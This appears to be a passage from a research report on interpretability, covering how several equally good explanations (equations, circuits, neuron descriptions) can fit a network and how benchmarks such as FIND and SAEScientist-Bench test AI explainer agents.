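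Finally, two explanations can predict the same output for every input and still describe different mechanisms. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. It could check that at least one is true, check that they are not both true, and combine the two results with AND. It could instead check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and combine those results with OR. Both methods give the same outputs for all four combinations of A and B, so finding out which one the network uses requires examining the steps in between. Ties like this don't affect a description of when a neuron fires, but they do affect claims about how a layer or a whole network works.

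### Two equations with one solution

Even complete and noiseless data can leave a tie. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, illustrate this with the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes certain waves. One common form is

u_t = −6u·u_x − u_xxx

where u is the height of the wave, u_t is its rate of change over time, u_x is its slope, and u_xxx is the third derivative with respect to position. One solution is a single hump that moves at speed c without changing shape:

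u = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct − a))

Here sech² is a bell-shaped curve and a sets the starting position. But anything that moves at speed c without changing shape also satisfies the one-way wave equation:

u_t = −c·u_x

Perfect measurements of the hump at every place and time could not show which equation produced it, because the two equations differ only in their predictions for other waves. In the first, c sets both the height and the speed of a hump, so taller humps move faster. In the second, every wave moves at the same speed. Measuring a second hump with a different height would show which equation is right.

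Scholl and colleagues work out when one solution is enough to determine its equation. They fix a list of quantities that may appear on the right-hand side, such as u, u_x and u_xxx, and a class of formulas that may combine them. Suppose a formula F in this class fits the solution, and the class also contains a formula H that isn't zero in general but equals zero everywhere on this solution. Then F + H fits exactly as well as F. If two different formulas both fit, their difference is such an H, so the equation is unique exactly when no such H exists. For the hump, one such H is c·u_x − 6u·u_x − u_xxx.

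What this requires depends on the class of formulas:

| Formulas allowed | When the equation is unique |
|---|---|
| Linear | Exactly when no listed quantity is a weighted sum of the others |
| Polynomial or algebraic | Exactly when no polynomial relation connects the quantities |
| Analytic (given locally by power series) | Whenever the quantities vary independently near at least one point, and in some other cases |
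| Any continuous formula | Exactly when the solution comes arbitrarily close to every combination of values |

Scholl and colleagues test whether the quantities vary independently by checking whether the Jacobian, the matrix of the quantities' rates of change in space and time, has full rank. With one dimension of space and one of time, the Jacobian's rank is at most two, so at most two quantities can pass. If the solution is an algebraic function, failing this test also proves that the algebraic equation isn't unique.

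A larger class of formulas contains more candidates for H, so uniqueness is harder to achieve. But a small class can give false reassurance. For example, the hump's height and its first three derivatives are linearly independent, so the one-way wave equation is the only linear equation in these quantities that fits. If the Korteweg–de Vries equation had produced the hump, a search limited to linear equations would return the wrong equation, along with a valid proof that no other linear equation in these quantities fits.

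Two formulas for a unit deep inside a network can also agree on every combination of inputs that the unit normally receives and disagree on the rest.

#### Noise makes ties harder to detect

Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) extended these tests to noisy measurements in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*. The quantities are dependent when the smallest singular value of a certain matrix is exactly zero, but even slight noise usually makes it positive. The researchers therefore divide the smallest singular value by the largest and compare the ratio with two thresholds. The test rules out a tie if the ratio is high enough and rules out uniqueness if it is low enough, but sometimes it can do neither.

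In experiments with linear equations, the method recognized unique equations until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but non-unique ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. For algebraic and analytic equations, the limits were about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Those tests need more derivatives, and estimating derivatives from data amplifies noise. This is less of a problem for units, because a computer can often calculate their activations and derivatives exactly.

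### Choosing by description length

When several formulas fit, researchers usually prefer the simplest. *Description length* makes this precise by adding the number of nats needed to state a formula to the number needed to state the data once the formula is known. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, show that the formula with the shortest total is also the most probable one given the data. For a formula m with k fitted constants and N data points, the total is approximately

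L(m) = (N/2)(log 2πs² + 1) + ((k + 1)/2) log N − log p(m)

The first term measures the errors, where s² is the mean squared error. The second grows with the number of constants. The third is larger for formulas with a lower p(m), the probability of the formula before seeing any data, which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base on how often each operator appears in a collection of real formulas. All three terms are in nats, so they can be added without a separate rule for weighing accuracy against simplicity. Halving s reduces the first term by 0.69 nats per data point, and a more complicated formula is better if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the other two.

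PySR's usual rule compares each formula on the front with the one before it, so it can never choose the first, which is the simplest. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from the constant 31 plus noise, using 12 combinations of sample size and noise level. PySR returned a formula more complicated than a constant every time, while their own program, which minimizes description length, always returned a constant. A researcher who applied PySR's rule to a unit with no pattern would likewise get a formula more complicated than a constant.

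The same idea works for units that either fire or don't. In the example with sixteen inputs, the language has four symbols (three concepts and AND), so each symbol costs log 4 = 1.4 nats and the conjunction needs three. If a description is wrong about w of n inputs, saying which ones costs the logarithm of the number of ways to choose w inputs from n. (Stating w itself adds the same amount to every description.) These are the totals in nats:

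| Description | Inputs 1–4 and 13–16 | With 5 and 9 added | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour word | 1.4 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| political text | 1.4 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| the word "party" | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| colour word AND political text | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With eight inputs, description length ranks the correct conjunction last and leaves the two single concepts, which also fit perfectly, tied for first. Adding inputs 5 and 9 shows that both single concepts are wrong, but they still rank above the conjunction because one mistake adds less to the total length than two extra symbols. The conjunction ranks first only when there are enough counterexamples to outweigh its extra length.

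*Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) proves a related result for equations. If the language contains a law that fits, the method recovers one in the limit of complete, noiseless data, and its complexity penalty selects the simplest. That law is guaranteed to be the true one only under an extra identifiability condition. For the moving hump, a preference for simplicity would lead to choosing the one-way wave equation, whatever had actually produced the hump.

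### When noise hides the right formula

If the data are noisy, the true formula can rank below one that fits much worse. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, chose formulas in two variables, generated between 25 and 400 data points from each, and added random noise. A program called the Bayesian machine scientist then sampled formulas according to how plausible they were given the data. If any sampled formula had a shorter description length than the true one, the researchers counted the true formula as unlearnable from that dataset.

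The experiment used 40 datasets at each noise level. For one formula with 100 data points, the true formula always won when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6, and almost never won when it was above 2. Above about 3, most of the sampled formulas were constants or nearly as simple.

To estimate where this *learnability transition* happens, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues compare the true formula with a constant. Let v be the variance of the true formula's output, s the standard deviation of the noise, k the number of constants in the true formula, and Δ the number of extra nats needed to state its form (the prior gap). The true formula leaves an error of s², while the constant leaves s² + v. Their description lengths are equal when

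(N/2) log(1 + v/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) log N

The left side is what the true formula saves in describing the data, and the right side is what it costs. Solving for the noise gives

s = √(v ÷ (e^(2Δ/N) × N^((k−1)/N) − 1))

Suppose that v = 1, N = 100, Δ = 10 and k = 3. The true formula then costs an extra 10 + log 100 = 14.6 nats, and the threshold is s = 1.72. Changing only the number of data points gives these thresholds:

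| Data points | Noise threshold | Variance due to the true formula at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 100 | 1.72 | 25% |
| 400 | 3.47 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 16.1 | 0.4% |

With enough data, the true formula is therefore learnable at any finite noise level. The threshold is an upper limit because a third formula may overtake the true one before the constant does, but in the experiments it was close to the actual transition. Above the threshold, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone, but using the wrong one does little harm to predictions because noise dominates the error. Predictions fell furthest short of the best possible around the transition.

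#### Many good but dissimilar formulas

Near the threshold, the shortest description was often neither the true formula nor the constant. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues infer that many other formulas become competitive there. Researchers call a group of roughly equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses contradict one another about a crime. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that very different equations often have about the same error.

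According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, all the good formulas resemble the true one when noise is low, so it hardly matters which one a search returns. When noise is near the threshold, the good formulas describe the data in incompatible ways. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that this seems to be normal for real datasets.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise leads to many models performing about equally well, and that a large enough set of these good models, called a Rashomon set, is likely to include a simple one. Someone who only needs predictions can then use the simple model without losing accuracy, but it may not be the one the network implements, so it can't be assumed to explain the network.

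#### Unexplained activity is not really noise

These results apply to units only by analogy, with whatever the description language can't express treated as noise. The theorem assumes that the noise at each data point is independent of the rest and that the true formula is in the language. But the input exactly determines what a description misses in a unit's activity, and its errors will often be similar for similar inputs. The language may also contain no exact description of the unit.

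The theorem's most encouraging result, that the true formula will eventually be selected given enough data if it is in the language, therefore doesn't carry over. When the language contains no true formula, more data can instead justify longer and longer formulas, each capturing slightly more of the unit's behavior. Beating a constant also means very little when there are many inputs. With Δ = 10 and k = 3 as before, a formula that explains just 1 per cent of a unit's variance has a shorter description length than a constant once there are about 3,600 inputs.

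The analogy suggests that when short descriptions explain little of a unit's activity, many dissimilar candidates will have similar scores. The five different force laws that PySR returned for Vafa and colleagues' transformer fit this pattern, as do the image neurons whose beam-search and optimal formulas had different meanings but nearly equal scores. Running the search on bootstrap samples can reveal some of these competing candidates.

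### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network's mechanism leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs.

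They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into one range for "false" and another for "true". The division is often ambiguous. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when A and B are both false, about 0.5 when one is true, and 1 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.3 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes AND. Both readings are valid as long as later neurons can be interpreted consistently. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

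The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. They used a stricter test called an *interchange intervention*. They ran the network on one input, replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested the two ways of computing XOR described at the start of this section. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

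Méloux and colleagues then trained many small networks on various logic gates. Among networks for which the search found an explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the neurons had less freedom.

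The number of different ideas is smaller than these totals. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations, and two circuits may differ by only one unnecessary connection. But the two XOR algorithms are different, and both passed the strictest test. Preferring simpler explanations didn't settle the matter either, since choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one.

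### Circuits in language models

Language models are too large to list all their circuits, but researchers can search for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a standard task in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They found one circuit in GPT-2 that does this, then searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, and each performed the task perfectly on its own.

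Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90 per cent of the second in place, yet the remaining network chooses correctly only 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The second circuit therefore isn't simply a backup for the first. Each circuit works in isolation, but that doesn't show how the full model uses the two together.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with one set of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The different connections therefore don't necessarily mean that the models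 copy rare words in a different way. When the researchers ran the same tests on small networks trained to use two different mechanisms, the tests detected the difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis instead of the words and reached a less reassuring result. The study applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to GPT-2 on the task with two names, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behavior mainly to early layers, and the second most common attributed it mainly to late layers.

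Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which the settings strongly affect. But even when the circuits were the same size and the statement left size out, 27 per cent of pairs differed on which layers mattered most. Mahale also found almost no agreement beyond chance in how the circuits behaved, so they weren't just different versions of one mechanism. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed, but they show that comparing two circuits' connections isn't enough to tell whether the circuits work in the same way.

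### Which ties can experiments break?

If two explanations make different predictions about some input, testing that input will decide between them, but researchers have to find it first. Varying the task in ways that shouldn't matter can help. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits found separately on different variants of the same task. Both circuits in a pair worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 cases, a problem that testing a single variant would not have revealed.

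Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well on all ordinary inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This could mean that the neurons carry information about the particular city, or that they supply a constant signal the model needs for every question. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions, the preference hardly changed, which supports the constant-signal explanation.

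In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three other models two-step questions, such as naming the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their activations on a question about the first step often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In some of the cases where the full group changed which answer the model preferred, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. This happened in 3 of 10 such cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Finding a group of neurons that can change the answer therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

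Researchers can also set a unit's inputs directly, which separates formulas that agree on every input the unit normally receives. But some competing explanations pass every test in use, as Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches did. Choosing among them would require a stricter definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation makes accurate predictions and allows people to control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Requiring a single explanation of a network would hold it to a stricter standard than physics meets. If all the equally good explanations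 give the same answer to the question someone needs answered, choosing among them can't cause a mistake.

Practical successes support this view. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) mentions concepts extracted from a chess program, which helped grandmasters improve, and directions inside language models that researchers can use to make the models refuse requests. Nobody had to prove that these were the only correct accounts of what the models do.

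Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation's success on one set of tests justifies confidence in it elsewhere only if the tests rule out explanations that would pass them but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stop working when the kind of text changes, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. In the chest X-ray example, "lung opacity" and "markings from one hospital" would be equally useful descriptions until someone used the model at a second hospital. The pragmatic view is strongest when people use an explanation under the conditions in which they tested it, but they often want explanations in order to anticipate new conditions.

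Joshi and colleagues instead propose keeping the ties and reporting them. Researchers should state what quantity their claim is about, which interventions they performed, and the *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value throughout an equivalence class and differs between classes. For example, when inputs 5 to 12 are missing, a researcher can't identify which of the three perfect descriptions is right, but can still conclude that the unit fires on colour words in political text, because all three agree on that.

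The purpose determines how small the class needs to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the group of directions that contains a concept, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. When an automatically generated description scores well on new text, they consider the score evidence that the description predicts when a feature is active. The score isn't evidence that the feature causes anything, or that the model uses the concept named in the description.

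Current practice often falls short of this standard. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results. Lin and Liu audited ten papers for *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Two people who coded a sample of 30 papers also found no such section.

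Others think there is a single right explanation to look for. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that every network contains an ideal explanation of its own behavior, consisting of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer; matching the final output is not enough. This standard would rule out many circuits that only reproduce the right answers.

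The results on XOR suggest why several explanations might still fit equally well. The network performs only one computation on its activations, so there is only one account at that level. Ties appear when someone simplifies that account, for instance by deciding which activations count as "true". Ayonrinde and Jaburi can be right that the network has one mechanism even if several short descriptions of it are equally faithful.

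Reporting a whole equivalence class is difficult because nobody can read 45,543 interpretations, and a search through English can't list descriptions that its explainer never proposed. A researcher can still report what the known members have in common. In every interpretation of the small network, the output is XOR, but a particular neuron may compute OR in one and AND in another. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the output, but a claim about that neuron also depends on where the researcher put the cut-off.

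## Telling a limited language from a weak search

A researcher whose method returns a poor description of a unit needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy. If the description language can't state the rule, it needs more concepts or operators. If the search missed the rule, it needs a larger budget or better proposals. If the probing set lacks inputs that reveal the rule, the researcher needs to add them. If the unit has no short description, further work on that unit is wasted. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, so they have to change one part of the method at a time and compare the results.

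### Four tests

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep fixed | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak search | Search exhaustively or with a larger budget | Language and inputs | The score rises |
| Limited language | Add concepts or operators | Inputs and number of candidates scored | The score rises |
| Unrepresentative probing set | Add new inputs | Language and search | The old description does worse, and a new search returns a better one |
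| No short description | Replace the unit with a known rule | Language, search and number of inputs | The search finds the known rule but nothing good for the real unit |

La Rosa and Gilpin give a clear example of a weak search. For one image neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. Their own search, which is guaranteed to find the optimal formula, returned "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Both searches used the same concepts, images and permitted formulas, so the difference must come from the search method.

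The language test is harder to interpret. Because the number of candidates is fixed, a higher score can't come from trying more of them, but it can come from the richer language making an old description short enough to find. Adding the tangent, for example, shortens sin(x)/cos(x) to tan(x). The researcher can check for this by rewriting the new description in the old language. If the rewritten version scores just as well, the old search missed it. If no reasonably short rewriting exists, the old language was too limited.

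New inputs should include some that fit the description and some that activate the unit without fitting it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) includes the first kind of check, testing whether a proposed concept strongly activates the neuron. Its concepts are about 1.5 times as likely to activate their neurons as those from the best earlier method. Like other tests that start from the description, this one can't reveal a second trigger that the description leaves out.

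Vafa and colleagues planted a known rule in their control experiment, where PySR recovered Newton's law from a simpler predictor. The planted rule has to be about as hard to find as the one the researcher is looking for. A method that can identify a unit firing on one text in ten may still fail on a feature that fires on one in ten thousand.

Changing only the language or only the search can also miss a problem that involves both. In the example with sixteen inputs, the best single concept has an IoU of 0.6. Widening the beam alone doesn't help, because the search already tries all three concepts. Allowing formulas but keeping a beam of width 1 raises the IoU to 0.75, and making both changes raises it to 1.

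### FIND, an early benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the right description of most real neurons, so it's hard to tell how often an explainer misses one. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, approached this by writing 2,275 functions with known rules and testing whether language models could work them out. The functions were of three types:

- 1,000 took a number, such as ax + b or a sine wave. Some had added noise, some gave meaningless values over part of their range, and some combined two simpler functions.
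- 1,000 changed a string of letters, for instance by reversing it or replacing one letter. Most applied two changes in a row.
- 275 imitated parts of a language model. Some measured how closely a word relates to a topic such as road transport, or to either of two topics. Others returned facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one region. A language model called Vicuna-13B played these parts by following written instructions.

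The models under test could run a function on any inputs they chose and see the outputs, but they couldn't see its code. In a second version, the model couldn't run experiments and instead received ten fixed inputs, two of which were related to the function. A third version provided the ten inputs and allowed experiments.

The models had to write Python code that reproduced each numeric or string function. Numeric code passed if its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the function's mean squared output, and string code had to give the right result on test inputs. An evaluator model graded each English description by using it to choose which of three examples came from the function. It did this ten times per function, and random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

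GPT-4 did best, but its code passed for only 33 per cent of numeric functions and 23 per cent of string functions. Its English descriptions of the string functions had a success rate of 82 per cent. This gap is largely due to the grading, because a description such as "reverses the word" can be enough to pick out the right example even if the function also changes the last letter. Overall, Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

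Combined functions and functions with a small corrupted region were especially difficult. A corrupted interval could be as short as 5 in a range from −128 to 128, so a model that tested widely spaced numbers could easily miss it. In other cases the model had the relevant outputs but misread them. One function fell smoothly from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between 4 and 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but its final description put the drop between −6 and 0. Python can express this function and the outputs showed where it fell, so neither the language nor the data caused the error.

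On the functions that responded to topics, GPT-4's success rate was 56 per cent when it chose all its own inputs and 89 per cent when it received the ten examples. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the models didn't search widely enough. The models tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. GPT-4 could have written "arachnids", but it lacked an input that would suggest the idea. The search for informative inputs can therefore fail separately from the search for a description. Once GPT-4 had the examples, experiments didn't improve its results on these functions. They did help with factual relations, where its success rate was 74 per cent with examples alone, 78 per cent with experiments alone and 92 per cent with both.

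Some of the planted rules were unreliable. Vicuna gave an average score of 0.99 to words people associated with physics, but only 0.51 to words they associated with politics. A model that failed to answer "politics" might have been describing what the function actually did.

### Later tests and newer models

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* plants rules inside actual transformers. It uses 84 small networks made by translating short programs into transformers and then retraining them so that their weights look more natural. The programs specify what each of 163 components does. An agent has to assign every component to one of five roles, describe it in English and work out the task of the whole network. The study also tested three of the models on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers:

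| Model | Planted: role correct | Planted: description quality | Planted: task correct | Llama: fully correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | not tested |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions of planted components and the worst of natural ones. In Llama, it often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of the answer. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but the reversal suggests that success on planted rules may not carry over to networks that learned their own rules.

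Natural circuits have a different drawback as a test, since agents may already have learned the published answer. The benchmark of planted circuits leaves out two versions of a much-studied task for this reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that apparent agreement with human-written explanations can hide deeper problems in the evaluation.

More recent models can be very good at finding a planted rule when they know roughly what to look for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models. Each flawed model underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or made the risk jump at an arbitrary point. Astra could only query the models, and it examined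 each one three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

These were whole prediction models with 25 inputs, not units inside a network, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem. Liu and Yang point out that the study doesn't show what Astra would find without that information.

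Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on the eight models without planted flaws. Some of the reports were accurate, since models trained on real data have irregularities of their own, but in 11 attempts the first problem listed couldn't be found in the model. A test that included only planted flaws would have missed this tendency. For the same reason, researchers should also test an explainer on units that have no rule.

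Astra also wrote a formula for each model. The typical formula had 128 terms, and the formulas matched the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976. An analyst's formulas with 42 terms reached 0.959. A search can therefore score well without finding a short description, and whether a unit has one depends partly on how much accuracy the reader will give up for a shorter one.

### Searching for the unit instead

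*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and has to find which of the 131,072 SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents it. The agent writes its own texts and can see either which features respond most or how strongly particular features respond. It then submits one feature, which the researchers compare with an expert's choice.

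The comparison uses three scores. Rank measures how high the feature comes among all the features active on texts about the concept, with the expert's feature set at 100. Activation measures how well the feature separates these texts from others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Steering measures how much more the model expresses the concept when the researchers strengthen the feature. There were 20 tasks, and ten agents attempted each one three times. These are some of the averages:

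| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents came close to the expert at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features had much less effect on what the model wrote. The comparison somewhat favors the expert. The researchers chose the expert's features using the scoring texts, which the agents never saw. The researchers also set the steering strength of the agents' features with a procedure that rejected incoherent output, but kept a preset strength for the expert's.

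Because the researchers recorded every query, they could tell at what point an agent lost the expert's feature. Two of the agents chose it about equally often but missed it in different ways:

| Outcome in 60 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expert's feature | 25 | 24 |
| Tested it but chose another | 27 | 9 |
| Saw it in the results but never tested it | 5 | 21 |
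| Remaining attempts | 3 | 6 |

The expert's feature nearly always appeared among the candidates, so giving these agents a longer list would have made little difference. Sonnet needed to test more of the candidates it had already found. Opus needed either better tests or better judgment about the results, at least where the expert's feature was the better choice.

Opus could design good tests. When looking for a feature that represents cats, it found one that scored 32.9 on a sentence about a cat, but also 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the expert's feature instead. But in one search for Portuguese, Opus submitted a feature that had scored higher on the English translation of a text (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8). As with GPT-4's misplaced drop, the agent had the evidence but drew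 the wrong conclusion from it.

A larger budget did help in at least one case. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the 80 most active features for each of eight Portuguese texts, but the feature it eventually chose was on none of these lists and appeared only when it extended them to 500. It separated Portuguese from other texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's feature (88.8 against 85.0). Its rank score was only 4, because many other features responded more strongly to the same texts.

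The expert's feature isn't always the best answer. For property listings, it had a steering score of 39, while two features that agents chose instead scored 90 and 94. However, those two made the model's writing incoherent in 33 and 53 per cent of outputs respectively. Rejecting the expert's feature may therefore be a reasonable trade-off, and the 27 attempts in which Opus did so aren't all search failures.

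### Wrong family or wrong details

*SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) divides failed searches in another way. The benchmark has 183 equations for surfaces in three dimensions, and the methods under test try to recover each equation from points on its surface. Methods based on language models recovered 4 per cent of the equations exactly, and traditional methods recovered 6 per cent.

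The two kinds of method tended to fail differently. On surfaces where height is a direct function of position, OpenEvolve, a system using the language model GPT-4o-mini, found an equation of the right form half the time, while PySR did so only a quarter of the time. But PySR was much better at getting the numbers right, and its surfaces were much closer to the true ones, with an average distance score of 0.13 compared with 2.69 for OpenEvolve.

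Kabra and colleagues examined ten target equations with trigonometric or exponential terms and sorted the failures of two language-model methods into two groups. In a *search failure*, the proposed equation uses the wrong family of functions, such as polynomials in place of sines. In an *equation-fitting failure*, it uses the right families but combines them wrongly or has poor constants. Both are optimization errors in this report's terms, because the language contains every target.

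The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better numerical optimizer can correct a constant, but it can't turn a polynomial into a sine. The methods rarely recovered from a wrong family of functions after about 200 rounds, which suggests starting again rather than continuing to refine. Correct hints about the surface's geometry or scientific field cut OpenEvolve's distance score from 2.93 to 1.16 on surfaces of this type, but left the score of another system, LaSR, almost unchanged. All the language models in the study were small, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

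Descriptions of units seem to fail in similar ways. GPT-5 chose the wrong family when it mistook the "Hates" feature for one about verbs. It chose the right family but drew the boundary too widely when it extended the "can't" feature to all negative contractions. Narrowing the description corrects only the second mistake.

Liu and Yang's results show that a program can do this kind of sorting. Of Astra's 1,089 checkable reports, 655 failed a check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Of these failures, 412 described a real effect that was too small to pass, 79 described something true of only some patients, and 164 described effects that the researchers couldn't find. Most of the failures were mistakes about size or scope. The researchers chose the thresholds for these groups after seeing the results, so the exact proportions are less certain than the overall pattern.

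Sorting descriptions of units would require a definition of "family", which English doesn't have. Semantic regexes come closer to providing one, because they distinguish exact strings, word forms and categories. Researchers could also make small changes to a failed description, such as replacing each concept with a slightly broader or narrower one, and check whether any version scores well. If one does, the original was nearly right. Polysemantic units would need a third group, since a description can be exactly right about one trigger and omit another. Without a known answer, a description that no small change improves could be in the wrong family, or the unit could have no short description.

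### What a failed search implies about a unit

How much a failed search reveals depends on how often the same method fails when a good description exists. Suppose a researcher thinks a unit is equally likely to have a short description or none, and that the method never returns a convincing description for a unit that has none. If the method misses a share m of the descriptions that do exist, then after a failure the probability that there is none is

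1 ÷ (1 + m)

Suppose a unit is equally likely to have a description in the language or to have none. The best agent in FIND missed 48 per cent of descriptions, and at that rate a failed search raises the probability that the unit has none to 68 per cent, which is only weak evidence. At Astra's miss rate of 4 per cent, the probability would rise to 96 per cent. But these rates come from planted rules, and using them for a real unit assumes that its description, if it has one, would be about as easy to find.

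Researchers conventionally call an image neuron uninterpretable if its best formula has an IoU below 0.04, which makes these neurons a useful test of this inference. Many formulas score alike on them, which slows the optimal search, so La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running only beam search on them. That makes sense for collecting good descriptions, but it means the search is weakest where it matters most for deciding whether a description exists. The neuron whose score rose from 0.036 to 0.040, for example, would have been wrongly called uninterpretable after beam search alone.

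Proving that nothing reaches 0.04 should be easier than finding the best formula. The program could start by discarding every partial formula whose upper limit is below 0.04. If none remained, it would have shown that the language contains no acceptable description of that neuron. How much time this would save depends on how tight the limits are.

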